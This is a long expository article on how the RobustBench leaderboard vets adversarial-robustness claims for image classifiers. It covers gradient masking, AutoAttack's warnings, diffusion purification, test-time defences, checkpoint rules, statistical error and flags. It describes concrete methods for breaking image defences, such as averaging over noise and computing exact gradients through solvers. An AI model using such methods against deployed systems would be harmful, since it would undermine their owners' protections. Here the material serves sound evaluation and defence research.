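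Two of the three attacks fail completely. One uses only the model's decisions and tries to follow the boundary between two classes, but the noise moves that boundary slightly on every run. The other estimates the gradient numerically by comparing the class scores of slightly different images. Those scores are now exactly 0 or 1, so the differences are zero as long as the winning class stays the same. The third attack still works because it tries rotations and shifts of the image by brute force, which doesn't require estimating a gradient or following a boundary.

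None of this makes the classifier meaningfully more robust. An attacker who has the code can delete the line that hides the scores, average over the noise, and attack the remaining model as they would any other. Croce and colleagues cite this example to support their restrictions. The defence breaks two of them, because its hard outputs have no usable gradient and its answer can change from run to run.

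### What AutoAttack's warnings catch

Maintainers can't always tell from a paper's description whether a model obeys the rules, so Croce and colleagues built automatic warnings into AutoAttack. The checks for randomness and for an optimisation loop run before the attacks start and use only the first batch of images, which holds 250 by default.

| Warning | What triggers it | What can get past it |
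|---|---|---|
| Randomised model | Repeated runs on the same images give different outputs | Randomness that does not show on the first batch |
| Zero gradients | The gradient for an image is exactly zero | Gradients that are not zero but point nowhere useful |
| Optimisation at test time | The model's code computes gradients while classifying | Loops that compute no gradients, such as a numerical equation solver |

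k-Winners-Take-All is an example of the gap in the second row. Its gradients exist but change erratically from point to point. Croce and colleagues spotted the problem because Square Attack did much better than the gradient-based attacks, and they then added a separate warning about unreliable scores that makes this comparison automatically.

AutoAttack prints its warnings without stopping the evaluation, so someone who runs it privately can overlook them and still report the score. For randomised models, the warning recommends a special version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 draws. That version runs only two attacks, both based on gradients, and leaves out Square Attack. A defence that combines noise with gradient masking is therefore tested without the one attack designed to get around masking. To check eligibility properly, maintainers have to read the model's code as well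 as the log.

### Borderline models on the leaderboard

The README lists several models that are hard to place. Two of them, which score 69.71% and 68.06% on CIFAR-10, combine a very accurate network with a more robust one, and the lower-scoring entry has a third network that decides how to mix the two outputs. Both reach about 95% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 93.68% for the top-ranked model. In a sense they adapt to each image, but they do so in a single pass through ordinary networks that give the same result each time. This satisfies the rules, which don't limit a model's complexity.

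Neural differential-equation models are harder to classify. They replace some of the network's layers with an equation that describes how the image's internal representation changes over time, and a numerical solver follows the equation step by step to an end point. Kang and colleagues designed one in 2021 so that slightly different starting points would settle towards the same stable state. A solver repeats a calculation many times but doesn't have to minimise anything, so whether it counts as an optimisation loop is a matter of interpretation. RobustBench lists a large model by Kang and colleagues with a revised score of 64.20%, but Croce, Gowal and colleagues treated the same method as a test-time defence. Francesco Croce is a lead author of both that study and RobustBench, so even the people closest to the rule have not classified the method consistently.

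The evidence suggests that the solver interferes with evaluation. For a smaller version built on an existing robust classifier, Kang and colleagues reported 57.76% robust accuracy, against 53.69% for the classifier alone. They also tested the full model on adversarial examples made on the plain classifier, but most of these images were unaltered because AutoAttack returns the original when it finds no adversarial example. Croce, Gowal and colleagues instead pushed every image as far as possible towards an error on the plain classifier, whether or not it got there, and tested the results on the full model. Its robust accuracy on 1,000 images was 52.2%, compared with 53.9% for the plain classifier, so the added layer had made the model slightly less robust.

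Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, traced the error to the gradients supplied to AutoAttack, the standard attack, which was itself strong enough. The original evaluation computed these gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation but depends on the solver for its accuracy. When Lee and Kim computed the gradient directly through every step, AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 49.28%.

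### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. A purification defence uses one to clean the incoming image before classification. It adds noise to drown out any adversarial change, removes the noise, and passes the result to a classifier. The best-known example is DiffPure, from 2022. The added noise makes the defence random, and the dozens of denoising steps cause the same memory problem as an optimisation loop.

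Lee and Kim avoided much of that problem with a shorter stand-in. The same total amount of noise can be removed in fewer, larger steps, and a computer can trace gradients through this shortened process. They then attacked the full defence with PGD, averaging over 20 draws of the noise. They also tested DISCO, which isn't a diffusion method. The drops on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit were very large:

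| Defence | Earlier way of computing gradients | Robust accuracy with it | Robust accuracy in Lee and Kim's strongest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | Backward-pass approximation | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | Backward-pass approximation | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | Backward-pass approximation | 47.18% | 0.00% |

They also ran AutoAttack with the improved gradients on two of these defences. It left DiffPure at 63.60% and ADP at 59.53%, so PGD with averaging was stronger by about 17 and 26 points. On the README's CIFAR-10 list of 76 models, DiffPure would rank 19th with 63.60% and 72nd with the 46.84% it scored under PGD with averaging. The figures come from 512 test images, so the exact ranks are unreliable, but sampling error can't explain a gap of 53 places. A leaderboard that had admitted DiffPure and run its normal test would have ranked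 it far too high.

Other teams have obtained similar numbers. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports a drop for DiffPure from 70.64% to 46.88% with a different attack. Croce, Gowal and colleagues had measured 33.7% for ADP a year before Lee and Kim measured 33.48%. This agreement doesn't prove the figures are final. *ADBM* (2024) judges even the improved evaluations of DiffPure insufficient, partly because the shortened process never yields the full gradient. It also stresses that such a test needs enough attack steps and noise samples.

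One could also remove the randomness before testing. Lucas and colleagues made DiffPure deterministic by using the same noise for every classification. Under APGD, its accuracy fell from 88% to 67%. Accuracy rose to 83% when the defence alternated between two noise patterns, and with three patterns it matched the original. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising and not from chance. Their attack was much weaker than later ones, so both 88% and 67% are probably far too high, and the experiment can't establish how much real robustness the denoising provides. It does show that evaluators can sometimes make a defence easier to attack by fixing the noise. A fixed-noise DiffPure would satisfy the rule on determinism, but it would still have a long denoising process.

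### Models that adapt at test time

Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021) proposed a test-time adaptation method, which adjusts the model and the input during testing to make the model's predictions less uncertain. They reported that it added more than 20 points to the best existing defences on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. AutoAttack was designed for models that stay the same during the attack, so the gain could mean that the defence is better or that the attack works poorly on a model that changes.

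Croce, Gowal and colleagues, who include one of Wang's co-authors, re-evaluated nine other defences that adapt at test time. They assumed an attacker who knows the whole procedure and all the weights, but not the state of the random number generator. They also measured each defence's underlying model without the adaptation. The table identifies each defence by its first author and year.

| Defence | Time to classify, relative to the underlying model | Reported robust accuracy | Re-evaluated | Underlying model alone |
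|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang 2021 | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Chen 2021 | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Wu 2021 | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Alfarra 2022 | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Shi 2020 | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Qian 2021 | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Hwang 2021 | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Mao 2021 | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Yoon 2021 (ADP) | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

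All figures are for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, except those for Chen 2021, which use the much easier limit of 2/255. For Mao 2021, the re-evaluation used batches of 50 images instead of the original 512.

Every reported figure was too high. Four of the defences weakened an already robust model, and a fifth left it unchanged. The other four improved models that had little or no robustness. Only ADP's gain, almost 34 points, is large, and it still leaves the model much less robust than ordinary adversarial training does. The final column separates the adaptation's contribution from the underlying model's robustness. Without it, Alfarra 2022's 66.6% would look respectable, even though all of it comes from the underlying model.

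Croce, Gowal and colleagues used eight combinations of attack techniques against the nine defences. Some defences needed backward-pass approximation, some averaging, and some adversarial examples made on another model. The strongest attack on Alfarra 2022 used only the predicted class and no gradients. Careful evaluation is therefore possible, but the study gives a maintainer recommendations rather than one program to run on every submission.

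### Randomised smoothing with certificates

Excluding randomised models is harder to defend when a model comes with a proof. In randomised smoothing, the proof starts from the share p of noisy copies that the underlying classifier gets right. If the noise has standard deviation σ, no change with an ℓ2 length below R can overturn the majority vote, where

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 80%, R is about 0.42. This falls just short of RobustBench's ℓ2 limit of 0.5, which would require p to be about 84%. The same 80% that causes so much trouble for a model judged on single runs therefore gives substantial protection to one that takes a vote. The guarantee strictly applies to a vote over all possible noise. Because p has to be estimated from a finite sample, the certificate carries a small chance of error, and a vote over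 only 100 copies can still occasionally go wrong, which is what a persistent attacker exploits.

In the RobustBench README, Croce and colleagues write that defences which break their rules often fail to improve robustness substantially, except for those with provable guarantees, such as randomised smoothing. Their rules still require a model with no randomness. RobustBench accepts deterministic models built for proofs, and lists one. But it has no column for a certified lower bound, so an entry for randomised smoothing would omit the one number that sets it apart. Fixing the noise would make the model deterministic but wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the statistical guarantee assumes that the noise is independent of the image, and an attacker who knows the fixed noise can choose the image to suit it.

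### Reliability before openness

Croce and colleagues say they would rather have scores that readers can trust than accept every kind of defence and risk drastic overestimates of robustness. They admit that this may bias the leaderboard, and promise to lift restrictions once someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded kinds.

The main objection is that the rules exclude whole lines of research because of a weakness in the test rather than in the defences. Croce, Gowal and colleagues themselves write that the restrictions "may unnecessarily limit the development of robust models", and they regard test-time adaptation as promising despite their own results. Exclusion also leaves the researchers whose models are hardest to evaluate to choose their own attacks. In two of the cases above, those choices overestimated robustness by more than 50 points.

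The measured results support the maintainers' position for now. None of the nine test-time defences significantly improved on the best ordinary models, and AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of purification by more than the gap between the top and the middle of the leaderboard. The objection is strongest for randomised smoothing, where the evidence of robustness is a proof and doesn't depend on the strength of any attack. A separate table for certified models would answer the objection without mixing proven robustness with robustness measured by attacks.

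RobustBench's README still listed all three restrictions in May 2026. Its latest news item is from May 2022, so the wording may be unchanged partly because of a lack of activity. But the condition for lifting the restrictions has not clearly been met either. Lee and Kim's procedure is the closest to a standard test for diffusion-based purification, but *ADBM* questioned its adequacy the following year. For test-time adaptation, which the RobustBench paper named as a possible extension in 2021, evaluators still have to tailor the attack to each defence.

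## Checking the published description and the trained model

For a permanent place on RobustBench, a defence must meet the three eligibility restrictions, and its submitter must also provide a paper and a checkpoint. The paper must describe the technique and be publicly available, but a preprint is enough. The checkpoint is the file of trained weights that produced the claimed score, and the submitter can share it privately with the maintainers. An entry without a checkpoint can get only a provisional listing.

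### How the two requirements have changed

The wording of the paper requirement has stayed nearly the same since 2020, while the checkpoint requirement has become more lenient.

| Version | Paper | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First preprint, 2020 | Publicly available, describes the technique, may be a preprint | Submitters must make it available |
| Workshop paper, ICLR 2021 | The same in fewer words | Submitters must make it available |
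| Conference paper, NeurIPS 2021 | The same as in 2020 | Submitters must share it, "not necessarily publicly" |
| README, copy of May 2026 | Submitters give a link, title, authors and venue | Submitters upload it publicly or e-mail it privately |

In the workshop paper, Croce and colleagues did not specify to whom a checkpoint had to be available. For the NeurIPS version, they added three words that allow researchers to keep their weights private.

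None of the versions requires the model's training code or sets a standard for how complete the paper must be. A short preprint that names the method but omits half the training settings would satisfy the wording. The README also lists an October 2019 CIFAR-10 model from a software library on GitHub, with the library's name in place of a paper title.

### What the paper and the weights each provide

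A model's weights determine its answers, but nobody can reliably tell from them which images the developer trained on. Two CIFAR-10 entries in the README come from the same 2020 preprint and use the same architecture. The model trained with extra images scores 65.87%, and the one trained without them scores 57.14%. If the leaderboard didn't mark the use of extra data, readers might attribute the gain of nearly 9 points to a new training method. A submitter might even have trained on the test images, in which case rerunning the model would only reproduce the inflated score. A paper can't rule this out, but it contains a public statement by named authors about their data, which others can challenge.

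The paper also states the threat model the designers had in mind. Croce and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, partly because it tested defences under threat models that nobody had trained them for. A low score may also reflect a different goal. The model third from the bottom of the README's CIFAR-10 list, with 43.21%, comes from a paper on reducing the computation needed for adversarial training. The model just below it, with 41.44%, comes from a paper on fitting robustness to each input rather than to one fixed limit. Croce and colleagues add footnotes to such entries because these aims strongly affect the results.

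Finally, a paper helps maintainers judge whether the score is credible. A high score with no explanation could come from gradient masking. If the paper attributes the gain to more data or a larger network, the score is easier to believe. If it describes a step that rounds the input, maintainers know to check the gradients.

Weights, on the other hand, let researchers measure properties that the paper doesn't cover. Using the checkpoints they had collected, Croce and colleagues found that robustness varied widely between classes and was especially low for "deer" under the ℓ∞ limit. They also found a clear correlation between a model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on similar sets of images, which suggests that the leaderboard results aren't peculiar to one test set.

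Maintainers who hold the weights can also rescore old entries when the test changes. Brain-Score's leaderboard compares artificial networks with measurements of brains and behaviour. Its *Submission System* makes rescoring an explicit purpose, and the maintainers score existing models on new benchmarks as well as new models on existing ones. RobustBench's founders promised to adopt a better standard attack, but they could apply it only to models whose weights they have. For the rest, they would have only old scores from a weaker attack.

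### Preprints or peer review

ProteinShake's *Leaderboard submission* sets a stricter rule for a leaderboard of models that work on protein structures, accepting only work that a journal or conference has already reviewed. The maintainers cannot review every submission in detail. Submitters enter their own results in the leaderboard's data file, and the maintainers strongly prefer, but do not require, a link to code that reproduces them. The leaderboard therefore relies on peer review in place of a check that RobustBench's maintainers carry out themselves.

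Peer review would be a poor substitute for checking an adversarial defence's published description and trained model, because reviewers usually judge a paper without running the model. The defences that researchers broke in the 2018 and 2020 surveys had all passed review at leading conferences.

A peer-review rule would also have made RobustBench slower and less complete. Of the 75 defences on the README's CIFAR-10 list for the ℓ∞ limit, 26 are listed with a preprint server or the reviewing site OpenReview as their venue. The three best entries of 2021 came from two preprints, so the rule would have removed the top of the table. One model appears in one of the README's lists with an April 2021 preprint and in another with a 2022 conference paper under a new title. The rule would have kept that model off the leaderboard until 2022.

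The README's preprint labels overstate the number of unreviewed papers because some labels are out of date. For example, the README lists the same 2023 paper as a preprint in its ℓ2 list and as an ICML paper in its ℓ∞ list.

Peer review covers some things that a rerun misses. A good reviewer asks whether the improvement comes from the cause the authors name, whether they compared their model with fair alternatives, and whether they left out settings that others would need. Under RobustBench's rule, an entry can appear before anyone outside the team has asked these questions. But the leaderboard ranks models by a number that its maintainers can measure, so a preprint with a rerun is better evidence for the ranking than an accepted paper without one. Peer review matters more for a leaderboard like ProteinShake, where the submitters' own numbers go into the table.

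### From the issue template to the metadata record

A submitter first opens an issue, or public message, in the project's GitHub repository, for which Croce and colleagues provide a template called "New Model(s)". To get the figures, the submitter loads the model in Python and passes it to RobustBench's benchmark function, along with the dataset, threat model, perturbation limit and number of test images. The function returns the model's ordinary accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack. It can also save both accuracies in a small text file of metadata, and the submitter fills in the rest of the file by hand.

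The README gives an example for a model that Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described in a 2020 paper, "Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning".

| Field | Entry for the Rice model | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Link, title and authors | The 2020 paper | Connects the score to a public description |
| Venue | ICML 2020 | Shows whether the work has passed peer review |
| Dataset and limit | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Defines the test, together with the norm, which is part of the file's location |
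| Additional data | No | Separates better methods from larger training sets |
| Forward passes | 1 | Shows how often the network runs to classify one image |
| Architecture | WideResNet-34-20 | Lets readers compare networks of similar size |
| Clean accuracy | 85.34% | Shows performance on unaltered images and helps to identify the weights |
| Reported robust accuracy | 58% | Preserves the authors' own claim |
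| AutoAttack accuracy | 53.42% | Provides the standardised score |

The two robustness figures differ by 4.58 points, or about 458 of the 10,000 test images. Up to half a point of this could be rounding, since the record gives the reported figure as a whole number. The remaining gap is about the size of the median drop that Croce and Hein found among CIFAR-10 models in 2020, so it is not unusual. Ranking the model by the reported 58% instead of 53.42% would still move it from 62nd to 39th on the README's list, ahead of 23 models that had been tested with a stronger attack.

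The maintainers kept the 58% on the leaderboard. Reported figures like this one let anyone calculate how much authors overestimate robustness, and whether this has changed over the years. Croce and colleagues needed them for their comparison of 54 models.

The record for the Rice model has no field for the random seed, the versions of the software libraries or the date of the test. It also has no fingerprint of the checkpoint. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does, and it would prove that the weights available today are the ones the maintainers tested. One of RobustBench's automatic tests partly checks this by classifying all 10,000 unaltered images and comparing the clean accuracy with the record. A different model would be unlikely to get exactly 8,534 of them right. The test takes little compute because it involves no attack. A quicker test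 on 200 images checks only whether accuracy exceeds a threshold such as 70%, which would reveal a broken file but not a mix-up between two good models.

Submitters who want to add a model to the Model Zoo themselves must also contribute the code that defines it. This may take one line for a standard architecture, but small departures from that architecture matter. The Rice model, for example, subtracts an average from each colour value and divides the result by a standard deviation before passing the image to the network. For red, the average is 0.4914 and the standard deviation is 0.2471, which changes the usual range of 0 to 1 to roughly −2 to 2. Loading the weights into a standard network without this step would feed it images on the wrong scale.

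The rescaling step also has to be inside the model for the attack to be fair. RobustBench applies the limit of 8/255 to the original image. If an evaluator rescaled the images first and then applied the same limit, the attacker could change the red values in the original image by only about 2/255, and the model would look much more robust than it is. A common format for loading models protects against this error and saves time.

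### Public and private submission

A public submission puts the model on the leaderboard and in the Model Zoo. For a private submission, the submitter uses the same issue template, marks the submission as private and e-mails the checkpoint to the maintainers. Croce and colleagues add the model only to the leaderboard and don't share the weights. Brain-Score does not yet support private code submissions, but its developers are working on it.

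| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model appears | Leaderboard and Model Zoo | Leaderboard |
| Who holds the weights | Anyone who downloads them | The submitter and the maintainers |
| Licence | MIT by default, or another that the submitter chooses | No public release of the weights |
| Who can run a new white-box attack | Anyone | The submitter and the maintainers |

The MIT licence lets people use, change and redistribute a model, including commercially, provided they keep the licence notice. Most models in the Model Zoo had this licence in 2021, according to Croce and colleagues. Others had more restrictive terms, such as a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. Researchers at a company might hesitate to work with such a model, but university groups could still attack it.

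The maintainers keep their own copies of public checkpoints instead of relying on links to authors' websites, which can disappear when a researcher changes jobs. The copies still depend on an outside service, Google Drive, where the collection of more than 80 models took up about 24 GB in 2021. According to the README, automatic downloads may not work in the latest stable release of the software, and users who have trouble should install the newest version from the repository.

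Public weights are the main safeguard against inflated scores after a model is listed. The maintainers invite outsiders to submit attacks that lower a score, but outsiders can't run a white-box attack on a model whose weights are private. They could ask the maintainers to run it, or train a similar model from the paper's description, but an attack that works on the copy may be less effective against the original. A private model could therefore keep a high position partly because few people can test it.

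A large collection of public models also helps researchers improve attacks. They often test new attacks on the same two well-known defences. When Croce and colleagues compared attacks on one of these, the best was only 0.03 percentage points better than the next best, so results on that defence barely distinguish good attacks from each other. Testing a new attack on dozens of different models is much more informative and makes it less likely that the attack works only on one or two familiar targets.

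The share of leaderboard models available for this purpose rose from 43% to 62% between the workshop paper and the NeurIPS version. In the workshop paper, Croce and colleagues counted 46 entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the ℓ∞ limit and 20 models for the same norm in the Model Zoo. In the NeurIPS version, they counted 63 and 39. Some authors had declined to join the Model Zoo, but not all the missing models were private, since the maintainers had not yet added some and the collection accepted only models written for PyTorch.

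Private submission is a reasonable compromise if the alternative is no checkpoint at all. The maintainers can confirm the score and rerun the model when they adopt a new attack. But in the long run, readers have less reason to trust the score of a private checkpoint than that of a public one, which many researchers have had the chance to lower. The leaderboard would be more informative if it showed next to each score whether the checkpoint is public or private.

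### The maintainers' rerun

RobustBench's maintainers run the standard evaluation themselves. This would reveal an invented figure, a mistake in the submitter's use of AutoAttack, or a checkpoint that isn't the one in the paper. To judge whether a discrepancy is suspicious, they need to know how much the result can vary for innocent reasons.

AutoAttack's random choices, which depend on a number called the seed, have very little effect on the robust accuracy it measures. When Croce and colleagues repeated the attack with four seeds, one CIFAR-10 model averaged 62.82%, with a standard deviation of 0.016 points, or fewer than two images in 10,000. If a submitter and the maintainers test the same CIFAR-10 checkpoint in the same way, even a difference of 0.1 points is too large to be caused by the seed.

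The README now lists 62.76% for that model. The small difference probably comes from a further attack that its authors ran, since Croce and colleagues mention that this attack sometimes gives slightly lower accuracy than AutoAttack alone. For the other three models in the seed test, the README's figures are within 0.02 points of the averages.

Software versions can matter more than seeds. When RobustBench's maintainers added ImageNet, they noticed that different versions of PyTorch and its image library, torchvision, changed the clean accuracy of the same model by up to 0.16 points, or 8 of the 5,000 images. They suspected that the cause was small differences in how the libraries resize images, and pinned the versions in the benchmark's installation requirements. They did not see this problem on the other datasets, whose images are already the right size.

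Croce and colleagues expect that library versions don't affect the overall ranking. This is plausible for models several points apart, but less so for models with close scores. The two best ImageNet models in the README score 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of 6 images. The reported shift is in clean accuracy, and the effect on robust accuracy could be smaller or larger. Preprocessing can also affect the ranking. In May 2022, the maintainers found that they had been resizing and cropping images unnecessarily in the ImageNet test for common corruptions, and the top two models swapped places after the correction.

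Preprocessing also makes ImageNet entries harder to compare in principle. Some models shrink or crop a photograph more than others, which changes how many colour values an attacker can alter. The maintainers treat resolution as part of the model's design, like its architecture, and apply the same ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 to every model. This is practical, but models with different resolutions aren't tested against exactly the same attack.

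Computing time limits how often anyone can repeat the test. The CIFAR-10 model in the seed test took 11.8 hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, testing the 76 models on the README's list would take about 37 days, and the largest networks would each take longer than 11.8 hours. A small team with several processors could therefore change the standard attack, but not every month.

A shorter attack could serve as a first check. Croce and colleagues used only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, with 3 target classes and 20 steps for each, when they studied differences between classes. The results differed from the full evaluation by less than 0.5 points on average. That isn't accurate enough for a ranking in which many models differ by less, but it would quickly reveal a wrong checkpoint or a claim that is 10 points too high.

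### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A score can be perfectly repeatable and still be an imprecise estimate of how the model would do on other images. The 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are a sample of the photographs that could have been in the test set. If a model's score is p (written as a fraction) and there are n images, the standard error from sampling is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 70% on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.46 percentage points, nearly 30 times the variation between seeds. For a score of 60% on 5,000 ImageNet images, the standard error is about 0.69 points. With the usual margin of two standard errors in each direction, the first model's score on a very large number of similar images could plausibly be anywhere from 69.1% to 70.9%. More seeds wouldn't narrow this range, because every run uses the same images.

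A gap of less than a point between two models can reflect a real difference in robustness. RobustBench tests every model on the same images, which removes much of the uncertainty from a comparison. If the sample contains many easy images, both models benefit. Only the images on which they disagree affect the difference between their scores.

The two best CIFAR-10 models in the README score 73.71% and 73.10%, a difference of 61 images. Let b be the number of images that only the first model gets right under attack, and c the number that only the second gets right. Then b − c is 61, and the standard error of this difference is roughly the square root of b + c. The table gives three hypothetical cases.

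| Images on which the models disagree | Only the first is right | Only the second is right | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 131 | 70 | 0.14 points | 4.3 |
| 1,001 | 531 | 470 | 0.32 points | 1.9 |
| 3,905 | 1,983 | 1,922 | 0.62 points | 1.0 |

The last row is what one would expect if the two models' errors were independent, and it matches the result of treating them as two separate samples. Models tend to fail on many of the same difficult images, so the true number of disagreements is probably much lower. The 0.61-point gap is clear evidence of a difference in the first case, borderline in the second and weak in the third. It meets the usual standard of about two standard errors only if the models disagree on fewer than roughly 970 images.

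This kind of comparison is called a paired test, and the version for right and wrong answers is McNemar's test. Readers can't run it from the leaderboard because the metadata record contains only totals. If both models are in the Model Zoo, readers can run the same attack on each and record which images each model still classifies correctly. The maintainers could make this easier by publishing a file for each entry with a 1 or a 0 for every test image, showing whether the model classified it correctly under attack.

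All models are tested on the same 5,000 ImageNet images, so the same paired test can be used for them. If each submitter had drawn a separate subset, a model could have gained or lost places because its images were easier or harder, and the comparison would have needed the larger error for separate samples. Even with pairing, the 6-image gap between the two leading ImageNet models would be meaningful only if they disagreed on very few images, so it is safer to regard them as tied.

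### Rerunning a checkpoint and retraining the method

Researchers usually read a leaderboard to learn which training methods work, but the maintainers test individual models. Retraining a network starts from different random weights and changes the order of the training images, so it produces a new model with a somewhat different score. The seed test described above repeated only the attack, on the same trained models, so its standard deviation of 0.016 points doesn't measure how much scores vary between training runs.

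Each entry has one checkpoint and one score, and the leaderboard has no data on repeated training. Research on backdoor defences has found large variation between repeated runs, which is a reason for caution, although the same may not be true of norm-bounded robustness.

The README does show that different weights from one paper can score noticeably differently. Two entries from a 2021 paper have the same architecture but score 61.56% and 62.54%. Judging by its name, the better one uses a moving average of the weights from successive training steps. Croce and colleagues mention such averaging as a common improvement among the best entries, along with early stopping, which keeps the weights from before the end of training. A submitter therefore has many checkpoints to choose from even after a single run.

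Choosing the best of several runs raises the score without improving the method. Suppose that repeated training gives scores with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A submitter who trains ten models and submits the best will, on average, score about 0.46 points above the method's mean. The models ranked 11th to 14th on the README's CIFAR-10 list score 66.56%, 66.10%, 65.87% and 65.79%, so a gain of that size could move an entry up by one or more places. The maintainers' rerun would confirm the score, because the submitted model does withstand AutoAttack that well on those test images.

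This matters little to someone who wants to download a robust model, since they will use the checkpoint itself. But a small difference between two checkpoints is weak evidence that a new training method beats an old one, even if a paired test shows that one model is better than the other. The test accounts for variation between images but not between training runs.

Maintainers can't realistically retrain every entry, because training a large model takes far more computation than attacking it, and submitters don't have to provide training code. Maintainers could instead require submitters to report how many models they trained, how they chose the one they submitted, and how widely the scores varied. Adding a metadata field for each would take maintainers almost no work, although they would have to trust the answers.

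## Listing an entry provisionally, correcting it and removing it

Maintainers list some models on the leaderboard before they have a checkpoint to rerun. Even after a rerun, a stronger attack can lower the score years later. Maintainers therefore need rules for listing scores they can't yet check and for correcting scores that turn out to be wrong.

### Entries without a checkpoint

Croce and colleagues let authors who have run AutoAttack on their own model add an entry temporarily without a checkpoint. The maintainers mark the entry as unverified and reserve the right to remove it if the checkpoint doesn't arrive, but they set no deadline and don't commit to removing it.

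The argument for this rule is that a leaderboard is useful only if it is up to date. A team may need its employer's permission to release weights, or may want to publish first. If the maintainers turned such a team away, the table might lack the best current model, and other researchers would compare their work with an outdated record. But the rule often saves little time, because the maintainers also accept checkpoints privately and a rerun often takes less than a day. Provisional listing therefore mainly helps teams that can't or won't share their weights even by e-mail.

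Requiring AutoAttack makes a self-reported score more credible, since the authors can't choose a weaker attack. As of April 2026, RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard for CIFAR-10 has eleven entries whose authors ran AutoAttack together with the MultiTargeted attack. Their figures are all between 0.01 and 0.13 points below the leaderboard's AutoAttack figures, so a competent team can get the number right. However, all eleven models come from three papers with overlapping authors, and their weights are public. Teams that don't release their weights may be less careful.

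A self-reported score can be wrong even if the authors used the right attack. They may have overlooked AutoAttack's warnings, tested too few images or rescaled the images outside the model. The maintainers would notice most of these mistakes if they reran the evaluation, but they can't do that without the weights, and outsiders can't attack the model either. An unverified score therefore doesn't face the corrections that other entries do. The authors also have little reason to send the checkpoint later, because they already have the publicity they wanted. A published deadline would give them a reason. The maintainers could, for example, show the date of listing next to the mark and delete the entry after three months without a checkpoint.

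The April 2026 leaderboard shows only current entries, so it is hard to tell how often authors have used the provisional route. None of its 99 entries is marked unverified. Perhaps every team eventually sent its checkpoint, the maintainers removed the entries that lacked one, or hardly anyone asked for a provisional listing.

Removal is generally rare. Croce and colleagues listed 46 models on the same leaderboard in late 2020, and at least 45 of them were still there in April 2026. Those still listed include four published defences with a robust accuracy between 0.00% and 1.35%. Keeping them is the right choice, because a reader who comes across one of these papers can look up the defence and see that it failed. If the maintainers deleted every broken defence, the reader might assume that nobody had tested it.

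### The 0.2-point reliability flag

AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness even when the model appears to satisfy all three eligibility restrictions. Croce and colleagues noticed this with k-Winners-Take-All (Xiao and colleagues, 2020), a defence whose gradients change erratically. Its reported robust accuracy was 52.4%. AutoAttack's three white-box attacks left it above 28%, and the black-box Square Attack then lowered it by more than 10 points, to 18.50%.

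As with thermometer encoding, a black-box attack succeeded where white-box attacks had failed, a warning sign that the gradients were misleading. The score after Square Attack isn't reliable either, because a random search can easily miss an adversarial example.

The maintainers therefore ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one. If a single run has a 10% chance of breaking a particular image, the chance that at least one of 30 independent runs breaks it is about 96%. Robust accuracy fell to 7.40%, so another 1,110 of the 10,000 test images were not robust. At AutoAttack's usual 5,000 queries per run, 30 runs need up to 150,000 queries for each image, so adding them to the standard test would require much more computation.

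Croce and colleagues then added a flag to AutoAttack that prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the white-box attacks have finished. That is 20 images on the full CIFAR-10 test set and 10 on the ImageNet subset. When an entry triggers the warning, the maintainers mark it on the leaderboard but keep its AutoAttack score visible. They also run additional adaptive attacks and encourage others to do the same.

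Suppose the white-box attacks leave 6,500 of 10,000 images correctly classified. If Square Attack breaks 12 of these, the score is 64.88% and AutoAttack prints no warning. If it breaks 45, the score is 64.55%, AutoAttack prints a warning, and the maintainers should investigate. The flagged score may still be correct, because Square Attack may have found all the adversarial examples that the other attacks missed.

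In 2021, k-Winners-Take-All was the only flagged entry. By April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the ℓ∞ limit had two, the other being the neural differential-equation model by Kang and colleagues. Another 65 entries are marked as having no warning, and the remaining 32, almost a third of the table, are marked "Unknown". Nearly all of these 32 models come from papers that first appeared in 2020 or earlier, so the maintainers probably tested them before introducing the flag. They could fill the gaps by running AutoAttack again wherever they still have the weights.

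The flag depends on Square Attack succeeding where the other attacks fail, so AutoAttack prints no warning if a defence weakens the gradient-based attacks and also withstands a few thousand random changes. Croce and colleagues introduced the threshold in response to a single model and do not estimate how often it would miss an overestimated score.

### External evaluations and the best known figure

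Anyone with a stronger attack can submit a result through a template in the project's GitHub repository. In the README, Croce and colleagues call AutoAttack and adaptive attacks complementary. They welcome outside results partly to discourage researchers from designing defences around AutoAttack. If the contributor supplies the altered images, the maintainers only need to confirm that each one is within the limit and run the model on it once.

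The leaderboard shows the AutoAttack score and the best known robust accuracy in separate columns, and the maintainers rank models by the second. In late 2020 it didn't have separate columns, and Croce and colleagues showed the model authors' figure if it was lower than AutoAttack's and explained the substitution in a note.

An outside attack can be useful even if it is weaker than AutoAttack overall. For example, AutoAttack might leave 6,000 of 10,000 images correctly classified, and a new attack might leave 6,100. If the new attack breaks 150 of the 6,000 images that survived AutoAttack, only 5,850 survive both, and the best known robust accuracy is 58.50%. Combining the results is fair because robust accuracy requires the model to withstand every allowed change, whichever attack finds it.

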